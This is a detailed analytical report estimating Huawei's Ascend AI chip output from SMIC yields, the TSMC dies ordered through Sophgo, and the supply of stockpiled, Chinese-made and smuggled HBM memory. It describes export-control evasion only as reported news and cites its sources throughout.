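The table probably overstates the 950's advantage, because SMIC makes its dies on the newer N+3 process, whose extra patterning steps each add a chance of misaligned layers. Ahmad and Wagner give no yield for N+3. If it has about 1.8 times as many defects per square centimetre as N+2, the 950 loses its advantage in computing power per wafer. At about 2.3 times, a wafer yields no more 950s than it would 910Cs.

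Published yield figures for the new process are too vague to settle this. SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, a repost of a Korean article, gives an expected yield of about 30% for SMIC's 5nm-class process, presumably N+3. If that figure is for a 400 mm² die, a wafer provides enough good dies for 21 Ascend 950s. If it is for a phone chip of about 140 mm², the Ascend die's yield would be only 3%, and a wafer would provide enough for two. An analysis in the forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II* argues that N+3 yield must reach at least 50% for Huawei to mass-produce the 950 in 2026. For a 400 mm² die, a 50% yield requires about 0.17 defects per cm², 28% fewer than CSIS's yield implies for the older process.

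The die sizes of Huawei's next chips may provide more evidence about SMIC's yields. Epoch AI reports that Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in 2028, although the 960 stays on N+3 and the 970's process will be only about 20% denser. Most of the gain will have to come from more silicon in each package. At 0.24 flaws per cm², a wafer would yield 13 chips if each used four 400 mm² dies, but fewer than five if each used two 800 mm² dies. If the 960 has large dies, Huawei is probably confident that SMIC's wafers have far fewer flaws than they did in early 2025.

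## The dies TSMC made for Huawei through Sophgo

Huawei got somewhere between 2 million and 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 by having another Chinese company, Sophgo, order them. Those dies could have gone into most of the Ascends that Huawei shipped through 2025, and possibly all of them. At 16 good dies per wafer, SMIC would need about 181,000 wafers to make 2.9 million dies, which is nine months of output from its whole 7nm line at the early-2025 rate of 20,000 wafers a month.

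### How the dies reached Huawei

The other company was Sophgo, a chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining hardware. According to a letter of 6 August from the House Select Committee on China (2026), Sophgo ordered the wafers as if for its own product and then diverted them to Huawei. A foundry can't tell from a chip's design who developed it or who will use it, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. At the time, a customer could also lie to the foundry about how powerful its chip was.

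Even so, Tom's Hardware thinks the order should have raised suspicion, because it came from a little-known company and the die had tens of billions of transistors and must have been expensive to develop. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC should not have made such a design for any company headquartered in China, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025).

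A teardown exposed the arrangement. On 9 October 2024 TechInsights reported finding an Ascend 910B on a Huawei training card, the Atlas 300T A2, according to Asia Times. TechInsights found a TSMC die inside the processor and told TSMC, which notified the Commerce Department. TSMC then found that the die matched Sophgo's design and stopped shipping to Sophgo, according to sources cited in The Standard's *US plans to blacklist company that ordered TSMC chip*.

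All three companies denied wrongdoing. On 18 October, the news site The Information reported that Commerce was investigating TSMC. TSMC replied that it was law-abiding and had a "robust and comprehensive export system", according to the Taipei Times (2024). It also said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. That can be true even if Huawei ended up with the dies, because TSMC's customer was Sophgo.

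Sophgo's denial is harder to reconcile with the evidence. It said on 27 October that it had "never engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei", and that it had given TSMC proof. Huawei denied ever bringing the 910B to market, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*, although TechInsights had just found one on a Huawei card. An unnamed Taiwanese official quoted by CSIS acknowledged that the dies "ended up in the hands of Huawei". The orders and shipping records are not public, so the case against Sophgo rests on the match between the two designs and on what officials have said.

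The US Commerce Department acted on that case within weeks. In November 2024 it ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips made at 7nm or better that could be used for AI. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the same trade blacklist as Huawei. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Commerce also blacklisted PowerAIR, a Singapore company suspected of diverting TSMC chips to Huawei.

The foundry rule followed in the same month. Under it, foundries can no longer rely only on a customer's description of a chip. They must presume that any chip made on a 16nm-class or better process is a restricted AI chip, and get a licence before exporting it unless an exception applies.

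### The investigation of TSMC

In April 2025, Reuters's sources said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so this figure is close to the legal maximum. Actual penalties can be far smaller. The disk-drive maker Seagate, which had shipped more than $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei, settled in 2023 for $300 million.

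Patel and colleagues wrote a week later that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", but Reuters had reported only that it could be fined that much and that Commerce had taken no public action. Commerce normally starts such a case by sending the company a proposed charging letter, which gives the dates and value of the alleged violations and allows 30 days for a reply. A published letter would be a much better guide to the number of wafers than anything now available.

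The Commerce Department declined to comment to Reuters. Kessler had told senators at his nomination hearing in February 2025 that reports of TSMC chips going to Huawei were "a huge concern". TSMC said it was cooperating. In its April 2025 annual report, the company disclosed that it had told the US and Taiwanese governments in October 2024 that a restricted entity might have received a chip it made for a customer. It added that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses its chips, and that it could not rule out further problems.

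The investigation appears unresolved. The House committee's letter of August 2026, nearly two years after the teardown, still refers to a "potential" $1 billion penalty.

### Three counts of the dies

| Source | Date | TSMC-made dies | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | March 2025 | more than 2 million | unnamed government officials |
| Heim, quoted by Reuters | early April 2025 | nearly 3 million | dies matching Sophgo's order that probably reached Huawei |
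| Patel and colleagues | mid-April 2025 | 2.9 million | given alongside about $500 million of wafers |

The three counts are consistent, since 2.9 million is "more than 2 million". But none has a published calculation, and they may share sources. CSIS thanks Heim for comments on a draft of its report, and Heim's figure appeared eight days before the nearly identical one from Patel and colleagues. The House committee cites SemiAnalysis for its reference to "millions" of dies, so that isn't a fourth count.

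Reuters calls the dies that Heim counted "chips". Notebookcheck confused dies with chips when it wrote that there were enough TSMC dies for nearly three million Ascend chips.

### What $500 million would buy

The money offers a rough check on the 2.9 million. A wafer holds about 80 Ascend dies, so the price that TSMC must have charged depends on how many of them worked:

> **price per wafer** = $500 million × 80 × die yield ÷ 2.9 million ≈ $13,800 × die yield

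| Die yield at TSMC | Good dies per wafer | Wafers for 2.9 million good dies | Implied price per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 39 | 74,000 | $6,800 |
| 65% | 52 | 56,000 | $9,000 |
| 73% | 58 | 50,000 | $10,000 |
| 100% | 80 | 36,000 | $13,800 |

TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, but a common rule of thumb is about $10,000 for a 7nm wafer. At that price, TSMC's yield on the Ascend die would have to be about 73%.

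The 49% yield in the first row assumes TSMC's 2020 defect density and counts only flawless dies of this size, which implies a suspiciously low price. If the cores cover 40% of the die, accepting dies with a few bad cores raises the usable share to about 65% at the same defect density, and the implied price to $9,000. TSMC could also have reached 73% counting only flawless dies if it had cut defects to a little under half the 2020 level, which is possible after several more years of running the process. So 2.9 million usable dies for $500 million is plausible, but it requires either good yields or a buyer who accepts imperfect dies.

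The counts may differ because CSIS's officials counted only flawless dies, while SemiAnalysis counted every die that Huawei could use. At $10,000 per wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, which contain just under 2 million flawless dies at a 49% yield. This explanation is a guess, and the officials may instead have given a safe minimum.

The $500 million is also uncertain, because Patel and colleagues may have got it by halving the $1 billion penalty that Reuters had just reported. They mention the two figures together. If so, the wafers may have cost more, because Reuters's sources said $1 billion *or more*. At $10,000 a wafer and a 49% yield, 2.9 million dies would cost about $740 million, which would allow a fine of nearly $1.5 billion.

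The 2.9 million may include every die on the wafers, even the broken ones, which would be worse for Huawei. The price would then be $13,800, which is high, and only 1.4 million to 1.9 million of the dies would be usable. Patel and colleagues probably mean working dies, because they write that the dies Huawei received "can be used" in both Ascend models. Confirming this would require Commerce's records.

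### Could TSMC's dies have supplied every chip?

SemiAnalysis's shipment figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to 1.31 million Ascends, which contain about 2 million logic dies. The next table adds packaging losses to that number and subtracts the stockpile to get the minimum number of dies SMIC must have supplied.

| Packaging yield | Dies needed, 2024 and 2025 | SMIC's minimum, if TSMC made 2 million | SMIC's minimum, if TSMC made 2.9 million |
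|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 million | about zero | none; 0.9 million left over |
| 80% | 2.5 million | 0.5 million | none; 0.4 million left over |
| 75% | 2.7 million | 0.7 million | none; 0.2 million left over |
| 50% | 4.0 million | 2.0 million | 1.1 million |

*The 75% row falls to 2.6 million dies needed if all the 2024 chips were single-die 910Bs.*

If TSMC made 2.9 million dies, Huawei could have built all the Ascend chips that SemiAnalysis counts without SMIC, as long as at least 70% of the packages worked. If TSMC made 2 million, SMIC would have had to supply about a quarter of the dies, assuming the 75% packaging yield that CSIS reports.

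The smaller stockpile also fits JP Morgan's estimate of 600,000 to 650,000 Chinese-made dies for 2025. Added to CSIS's 2 million, these come to about 2.6 million, close to the 2.7 million needed. The match is loose because JP Morgan counts dies differently, but it shows that the main estimates can all be roughly right.

SemiAnalysis's figures suggest that SMIC contributed very little. In April 2025, the firm estimated that the TSMC dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, assuming every die was used and none were lost in packaging. Subtracting a quarter for such losses leaves 600,000 910Bs and about 790,000 910Cs. The firm's September figures for the same two years show shipments of roughly 600,000 910Bs and 700,000 910Cs. TSMC's dies alone would therefore cover roughly all the 910Bs shipped and all the 910Cs, with enough left over for about 90,000 more 910Cs. In April,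 Patel and colleagues also wrote that TSMC had made the dies for "the vast majority" of 910Bs and 910Cs.

But the test doesn't show that SMIC made few dies. It compares the stockpile with the chips Huawei finished, and a die that SMIC made but Huawei hadn't yet packaged doesn't appear in that comparison. To work out SMIC's production, one would also have to know how many dies were in storage:

> **SMIC's good dies** = dies used in packaging + dies left in stock − dies from TSMC

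Outsiders don't know how many dies Huawei has left in stock, and the number could be large. Patel and colleagues argue that in 2025 Huawei had more logic dies than it had memory for. SemiAnalysis thought SMIC could make at most 1.2 million dies in the last quarter of that year. If it did, Huawei would have entered 2026 with at least 1.4 million unused dies, using the 2.9 million count. That is enough for more than 500,000 working 910Cs. SMIC could have made over a million Ascend dies in 2025 without any of them reaching a customer by December.

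The argument that SMIC contributed little is therefore much stronger for chips shipped than for dies made. McGuire's suggestion that TSMC may have made nearly all the dies in 910Bs and 910Cs is consistent with what shipped, but it doesn't show whether SMIC was ready by then to take over production.

### What the teardowns found

Teardowns provide direct evidence of who made the dies in particular chips. TechInsights found a TSMC die in the 910B it examined in 2024 and, a year later, in several samples of the 910C. Bloomberg reported that the second result showed Huawei had used foreign parts in "at least some" of its leading processors. Patel and colleagues made a broader claim in April 2025, writing that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained both the 910B and the 910C, and that "every single one used TSMC dies".

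One possible exception is the photographed 910B die that gave the dimensions, which SMIC allegedly made.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many chips the labs opened, and none of the accounts gives a number. If SMIC had made the dies in 45% of all Ascends and a lab picked five chips at random, the chance that all five contained TSMC dies would be one in 20. Five such results would therefore make an SMIC share above 45% unlikely, but a share of 30% or 40% would remain quite possible. With ten samples the limit would fall to 26%, and with thirty to about 10%.

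Real samples also aren't random, because a lab takes apart whatever it can buy. Several chips from one seller may come from the same production batch, and the lab probably can't buy the Ascends that Huawei keeps for its own cloud. Samples are also older than the reports on them, so a 910C in an October 2025 teardown may predate most of the increase in SMIC's output, which SemiAnalysis expected later in the year.

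The stockpile test shows that TSMC's dies could have supplied nearly all the chips, and the teardowns show that Huawei was still using them in its best model in 2025. Together they make it likely that most Ascends shipped by mid-2025 had TSMC dies. There is little public evidence for the last months of 2025, when SMIC was supposed to be catching up.

### When the stockpile ran out

SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026, and its other numbers show what that date assumes.

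Assuming a 75% packaging yield, Huawei used about 750,000 dies in 2024 and 1.9 million in 2025. If it started with 2.9 million TSMC dies and used none from SMIC, about 200,000 were left at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis forecast that a lack of memory would limit Huawei to between 250,000 and 300,000 910Cs in 2026, which would take 56,000 to 67,000 dies a month. At that rate, the remaining 200,000 would run out around April 2026.

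So SemiAnalysis's date is plausible if Huawei used TSMC's dies first and hardly any of SMIC's. For every 100,000 SMIC dies Huawei used in place of TSMC's, the stockpile would have lasted six or seven weeks longer.

With CSIS's minimum of 2 million dies, the stock would have run out much earlier. Huawei would have had 1.25 million left after 2024 and, at the average pace of 2025, would have packaged the last of them that August. The 910Cs it made in the autumn would then have needed SMIC dies. Output probably rose during 2025, which would make the date somewhat later.

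Epoch AI writes that Huawei spent much of its foreign stockpile, including memory as well as logic dies, on 2025 production, and its forecast assumes the rest will be used up in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026, which would require nearly 1.1 million dies at the 80% packaging yield it uses. Even the larger TSMC stockpile would have had only about 400,000 dies left by then. If the 910C forecast is right, SMIC must provide roughly 700,000 dies for those chips, from new production or its own unused stock.

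Any remaining TSMC dies can be used only in the 910B and 910C, so the stockpile matters less as the Ascend 950 replaces those chips. A teardown of several 910Cs from late 2026 would be a good test of whether Huawei has any left. If they contained SMIC dies, the TSMC stock would probably be gone.

### Other possible routes to TSMC

All of these dates are based on the assumption that TSMC's deliveries ended when it cut off Sophgo in October 2024. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues mentioned a rumour that Huawei was still receiving wafers through another company, but said they couldn't verify it. Their later claims about continued access concern Huawei's server processors and network switches, which would not add to the stock of Ascend dies.

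TSMC ended its relationship with another suspicious customer, PowerAIR, in early 2025 after an internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware. The House committee writes that TSMC has also cut ties with "other firms" over similar concerns. Neither source says how many dies these firms obtained or whether any were for Ascend chips.

The foundry rule should have made a second Sophgo much harder to set up, but its legal footing became uncertain in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate Biden-era regulation on worldwide chip exports. The foundry rule's licence requirement had first appeared in that regulation, so a foundry could argue that the requirement had lapsed too. Senator Elizabeth Warren called this a loophole that "remains open today" in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in July. A month earlier, according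 to the Miami Herald, Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim had raised a related concern that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms might be able to order custom chips from TSMC.

These letters describe what the rules might allow and don't report any new diversion of Ascend dies. The House committee, one of the strongest critics of BIS's enforcement, writes that, as far as it knows, TSMC and other foundries have followed the foundry rule. It asked BIS for a briefing on whether any diversion had come to light. TSMC still treats the rule as binding, and tells shareholders in its annual report for 2025 that it may need a licence for chips made on 16nm or better processes.

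In November 2026 BIS tightened the requirements again. Foundries can no longer rely on a customer's specifications to judge how powerful a design is, and chip designers have to prove that their products comply. Morales (2026) reports in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that TSMC paused these shipments in response. The pause shows that Chinese firms had remained TSMC customers for less advanced chips until then, so someone could still have tried to place a disguised order through one of their accounts.

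Even a modest leak of TSMC wafers to Huawei would raise the count of Ascend chips. At $10,000 a wafer, $100 million would buy 10,000 wafers. Those would contain 390,000 to 580,000 good Ascend dies, enough for about 150,000 to 220,000 working 910Cs if Huawei had the memory. Teardowns alone might not reveal the leak, because a newly smuggled TSMC die would look the same as one from the old stockpile unless it carried a date. There is no public evidence of a leak on that scale, so the best estimate is that Huawei's supply of TSMC-made Ascend dies stopped growing in late 2024.

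## The memory limit: HBM stockpiled, smuggled and made in China

To turn TSMC's dies into 910Cs, Huawei also needs eight HBM stacks per chip. It got most of its stacks from South Korea before US export controls stopped the sales at the end of 2024. SemiAnalysis argues that memory limits Ascend output more than SMIC does. Whether that is right depends on how long those stacks lasted and how quickly Chinese makers can replace them.

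### Why HBM is hard to make

HBM is a special form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The maker etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper so that signals can pass straight through each memory die. It then grinds the wafer down to about 50 micrometres, roughly half the thickness of a sheet of paper, and cuts it into dies. It stacks eight or more of these dies and joins each to the one below with tiny solder bumps.

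Every layer in an HBM stack adds a risk of failure. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) lists cracked dies, warping, heat stress and faulty bonds among the common problems. A maker that finds a bad die before stacking loses only that die, but a bad bond can ruin a whole stack of good ones. If each layer has a 95.6% chance of success, 70% of eight-layer stacks work, but only 59% of twelve-layer stacks do.

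Wang and colleagues assume a stacking yield of 70% for the eight-layer HBM3 made by CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. They also assume that only about 35% of CXMT's memory dies are good enough to stack, because HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and have to perform better. Together these give an overall yield of about 25%, so CXMT has to make about 33 memory dies for each working stack of eight.

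Buyers can't add the HBM later, because a circuit board can't hold the more than 1,000 wires that connect a recent HBM stack to its processor, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*. Slower memory would leave the processor idle while it waits for data, which is the problem HBM is meant to solve, as ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* explains. Huawei can design a different chip around slower memory, as it probably did with one version of the Ascend 950, but it can't put that memory into a 910C.

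### The foreign stockpile

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024, between the announcement of the US controls on HBM and the compliance deadline. They estimate Samsung's total shipments at 11.4 million stacks, and the total from all suppliers and routes at 13 million. Samsung had spare HBM because it had failed to win orders from Western makers of AI chips, and its Chinese customers passed the stacks on to Huawei. The buyers had plenty of warning because the press had reported for months that controls were coming.

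Each 910C uses eight HBM stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips. If a fifth of the assembled chips fail, as Epoch AI assumes, that leaves 1.3 million working chips.

Most of Samsung's stacks were eight-layer HBM2E, an older generation, according to Epoch AI. That matches the older Samsung and SK Hynix memory that TechInsights found in the 910C. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* mentions no Chinese HBM. The SK Hynix memory is consistent with Samsung's large share of the stockpile. If SK Hynix had supplied all of the 1.6 million stacks that didn't come directly from Samsung, and each chip held one company's memory, a lab that opened five random 910Cs would have about an even chance of finding SK Hynix memory in at least one.

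Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information in November 2026 that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix added that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. These statements don't rule out the stockpile, because Samsung could sell to other Chinese buyers until the controls took effect, and a supplier may not know where its memory ends up, as TSMC said of the dies it made for Sophgo.

The figure of 13 million stacks comes from SemiAnalysis alone. The only separate evidence on the stockpile's size is CSIS's report that Huawei had at least a year's supply. Making the 805,000 Ascends that SemiAnalysis estimates for 2025 would take about 7.3 million stacks at an 80% packaging yield, so CSIS's report is consistent with a stockpile of 13 million or a much smaller one.

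### How much was left for 2026

Epoch AI estimates how much of the HBM stockpile remained by subtracting the memory in the chips Huawei had already made. It assumes 80% of the stockpile went to Huawei, and counts about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs for late 2024 and all of 2025.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| China's stockpile | 13.0 million stacks |
| Huawei's 80% | 10.4 million stacks |
| In 300,000 working 910Bs, at four each | 1.2 million stacks |
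| In 610,000 working 910Cs, at eight each | 4.9 million stacks |
| Used in total, if 80% of packages work | 7.6 million stacks |
| Left for 2026 | 2.8 million stacks |
| 910Cs that Huawei can assemble from these | 350,000 |
| 910Cs that work, at 80% | 280,000 |

The number of stacks left depends heavily on Huawei's share of the stockpile, because the subtraction removes most of that share. A share of 80% leaves almost twice as many stacks as a share of 70%.

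| Huawei's share | Stacks left | More working 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 million | 20,000 |
| 70% | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| 80% | 2.8 million | 280,000 |
| 90% | 4.1 million | 410,000 |
| 100% | 5.4 million | 540,000 |

Epoch AI doesn't give evidence for the 80%. It uses the same share for smuggled memory, where it explains that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce. Huawei could have bought more than its share if it was quicker to stockpile than its competitors, or less if Cambricon and others were equally quick.

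The estimate also depends on how many 910Cs Huawei has already made. If Huawei split its 2025 output evenly between the two models, as Bernstein expected, it used only about 5.9 million HBM stacks, leaving enough for about 455,000 more 910Cs.

A bigger problem is that the 13 million stacks may include some already used earlier in 2024. Epoch AI treats the figure as what Huawei and others held near the end of that year, but Patel and colleagues write only that China "has procured" that many, which could be a running total. By SemiAnalysis's figures, the Ascends shipped in 2024 and 2025 contain about 8.1 million stacks, and Huawei would have used about 10.1 million to make them after packaging losses. The rest of its 10.4 million would make only about 30,000 more 910Cs.

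If 13 million is a running total, the surplus in Epoch AI's estimate consists mostly of stacks that had already shipped in 910Bs. That would explain why Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by about the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate leaves plenty.

### What Chinese makers can add

Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT was processing about 265,000 DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2025, only 5,000 of them for HBM. They expect its HBM production to reach nearly 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

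Ordinary DRAM is a better business for CXMT than HBM. A worldwide shortage has pushed up DRAM prices, and a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of CXMT's HBM and earns a higher profit margin. Ordinary products brought in about 99% of the company's revenue in 2025, and its listing prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect that government pressure will move more wafers to HBM, but CXMT must also install equipment to convert its lines.

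Forecasts of the resulting supply for 2026 differ by a factor of more than three. Patel and colleagues expected about 2 million stacks from CXMT, while Grunewald's median is 7 million. In 910Cs, that is the difference between 250,000 and 875,000 before packaging losses. Both forecasts have to satisfy the same calculation:

> **HBM stacks** = HBM wafers × memory dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per stack × stacking yield

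About 520 memory dies fit on a wafer if each is 11 mm square, a typical size for HBM. That is enough for 65 eight-layer stacks if nothing fails, but only 16 at the yields that Wang and colleagues assume. The next table applies this calculation to their wafer estimates, assuming that CXMT adds HBM wafers at a steady pace through 2026. It also shows the overall yield CXMT would need to make 7 million stacks.

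| Wafers counted towards 2026 | Number of wafers | Stacks, at 16 per wafer | Yield needed for 7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started August 2025 to July 2026 | 110,000 | 1.8 million | 97% |
| Started January to December 2026 | 210,000 | 3.4 million | 51% |
| 30,000 a month for the whole year | 360,000 | 5.8 million | 30% |

The first row, which uses Epoch AI's five-month delay, is close to SemiAnalysis's 2 million. A count of all finished stacks, including those Huawei hasn't packaged, would fall between the first two rows.

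Grunewald's figure of 7 million is plausible only if CXMT had reached its year-end wafer level by January, if its yields were about twice SemiAnalysis's estimate, or if it allocated more wafers to HBM. CXMT could allocate more, since 30,000 wafers is less than a tenth of its expected capacity. The speed of the ramp probably matters most, because treating the year-end wafer level as a full-year average more than triples the count, even at the same yield.

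Epoch AI's own forecast is near the low end. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM in 2026 to be enough for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version of the 950 that uses four HBM stacks. At an 80% packaging yield, making that many chips takes 1.2 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, and that XMC, a smaller Chinese maker, produces a tenth as much as CXMT. The forecast implies that CXMT makes about 1.4 million stacks and XMC about 140,000.

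XMC's share is enough for only about 28,000 chips. The one-to-ten ratio is an assumption, but doubling XMC's output would change the year's Ascend count by a few per cent at most. Other Chinese companies are building DRAM plants too. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026* lists Swaysure, JHICC and YMTC, but its capacity figures are for DRAM in general. JHICC's first large phase is only due to receive equipment by the end of 2026.

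### CXMT's progress during 2026

Reports from 2026 favour the lower forecasts. Mujtaba reported in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT had delayed its HBM3 to the second half of the year. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to make eight-layer HBM3 reliably and might skip to the next generation, HBM3E.

At the end of August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described this as risk production, a trial run before a process is ready for volume production, and reported that mass production could follow in 2027. That would explain why Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) described limited production in late October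 as still up to two months away.

Reuters reported that CXMT's HBM3E yield was 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. That range includes the 25% that Wang and colleagues had assumed for HBM3, though they expected lower yields for harder products. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. One source said CXMT had also sent customers an updated version with changes meant to raise the yield.

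If the five-month delay is right, almost no HBM3E made in late 2026 will be in Ascend chips before 2027. The 950DT needs at least HBM3-class memory, so Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips depends on CXMT having made HBM3 in quantity in the first half of 2026, when it was reportedly still struggling to do so. Unless CXMT did better than reported, even Epoch AI's low forecast for Chinese HBM is probably too high.

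Huawei also may not be the first to get CXMT's HBM3E. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) names Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, as the companies that received samples in October. That isn't strong evidence against Huawei's 75% share, because Huawei may be getting a custom product instead.

Huawei has its own brands of memory, HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT. It has not disclosed who makes them or where, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Huawei also plans to present its own HBM design at an engineering conference in February 2027, according to *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026) on the Japanese technology site すまほん!!.

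A new design can make each stack faster, but a factory still has to make the DRAM dies. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to develop custom HBM together. If they do, HiZQ stacks are part of CXMT's output, and an estimate that adds them to CXMT's total would count the same wafers twice.

### Smuggled memory

US rules ban exports of HBM on its own to China, but the limits on finished packages depend on the power of the processor. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), which summarises The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, describes how smugglers use this gap. One smuggler's company designs processors too weak to be useful in data centres. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them, and the packages are shipped legally to Hong Kong. Couriers carry them into mainland China, where workshops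 heat them until the solder softens, remove the memory and throw the processors away.

Many stacks crack or warp during removal, so Huawei can use fewer than leave South Korea. In October 2025, Notebookcheck had already mentioned memory desoldered from packages built for the purpose. Wang and colleagues describe other routes, including resale through Chinese companies' foreign offices and partners.

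Nobody has published a count of smuggled stacks. TechRadar, which Stan quotes, pointed out that The Information's report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures or failure rates.

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's supply of smuggled HBM, but calls the estimate "highly speculative" and says readers should treat it as a scenario. It uses the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, which it describes as Samsung distributors that have allegedly helped smuggle HBM to China. It treats revenue above their normal level as HBM sales, converts the money to memory at $15 per gigabyte, and assumes Huawei gets 80% of it. That would be enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 950DTs in 2026. Assuming an 80% packaging yield, those chip counts imply roughly $450 million of above-normal revenue in 2025 and $180 million in 2026.

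Revenue can rise for other reasons, especially when memory prices are rising fast. Patel and colleagues, who had accused the two companies of the scheme, wrote in September 2025 that the companies' revenue had returned to normal. They believed this route had closed.

The price is just as uncertain. Epoch AI assumes $15 per gigabyte, or $360 for a 24 GB stack. That fits a Shenzhen broker's account that an HBM3E unit cost several hundred dollars in late 2025, but by November 2026 the broker's price was about $4,000. If the distributors had charged that much, the same revenue would have bought enough memory for only about 7,000 950DTs in 2026. They probably charged less, because the broker's price also covers couriers, workshops and broken stacks, but even doubling Epoch AI's assumed price would halve its estimate.

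The 2025 part of the estimate also relies on a questionable assumption by Epoch AI that the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E and that Huawei used it in that year's 910Cs. That would have left enough of the older stockpile for 150,000 more 910Cs in 2026, raising the total from 280,000 to 430,000. But the published teardowns found older memory in the 910C, and different generations of HBM often need different connections on the processor. If the 910C can't use HBM3, the total goes back to 280,000.

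The broker's price also suggests that smuggled memory now goes into the 950DT rather than the 910C. Reuters reported in September that a 910C board sold for a little over 110,000 yuan, or about $16,000. Eight HBM3E stacks at $4,000 each would cost twice that. The 950DT needs only four stacks, costing $16,000. Huawei quotes more than 250,000 yuan for it, or about $37,000, so the company could still make money on a 950DT with smuggled memory.

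Huawei seems to expect the shortage to continue. According to Stan, it has told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. If customers supply HBM, an estimate based only on Huawei's own purchases and Chinese production will miss some chips.

### When memory is the limit

Patel and colleagues base their case that memory is the limit mainly on supply, but they also point to trade talks in which China asked the United States to relax its HBM controls. China didn't ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines, which suggests its officials thought memory was the more urgent problem. They may also have asked for what they thought they could get.

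HBM almost certainly didn't limit Ascend output in 2024. Huawei could buy the memory through other Chinese firms for nearly the whole year, and China finished the year with millions of unused stacks.

The evidence on whether memory limited production in 2025 is mixed. Memory was the limit if Huawei had fewer than four stacks for each good die. Huawei had about 1.3 million to 2.2 million TSMC dies left after 2024, depending on the size of the stockpile, and JP Morgan forecast about 600,000 more from SMIC. The table compares the memory those dies would need with the two readings of the 13 million stacks, assuming Huawei got 80% in each case.

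| Good dies available in 2025 | Stacks needed | If Huawei had 10.4 million stacks | If it had 7.6 million left after 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 7.6 million | Dies are scarce | About even |
| 2.8 million | 11.2 million | Memory is scarce | Memory is scarce |

1.9 million dies would have been just enough for Huawei to make the roughly 800,000 chips in the main estimates, so Bernstein could be right that foundry capacity limited output. If SMIC made more than 600,000 dies, as SemiAnalysis thinks, memory was probably the limit. Even then, Huawei might have run short of memory only near the end of the year.

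The case that memory limits production is much stronger in 2026. At CSIS's yield, one SMIC wafer provides enough dies for eight 910Cs, while one CXMT wafer provides enough memory for only two. Huawei would therefore need about four memory wafers for every logic wafer to build 910Cs entirely from Chinese parts. The 110,000 HBM wafers in the earlier table would match only about 2,300 SMIC wafers a month, fewer than JP Morgan's forecast implies for Ascend in 2025. The 950DT needs even more memory wafers per logic wafer, because its smaller logic dies give about 27 chips per wafer while a memory wafer supplies enough for only four.

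Sources told Reuters that Chinese AI chipmakers couldn't get enough advanced memory to raise output. Huawei's request that customers find their own HBM is consistent with that shortage, as is CXMT's decision to start production even though it has to discard most of what it makes.

Higher prices for Ascend chips don't show that HBM in particular was short, because prices for all kinds of DRAM were rising. Between January and September 2026, the price of a 910C rose by about 22%, according to Reuters, but the price of the 950PR, which probably doesn't use HBM, rose by about a third.

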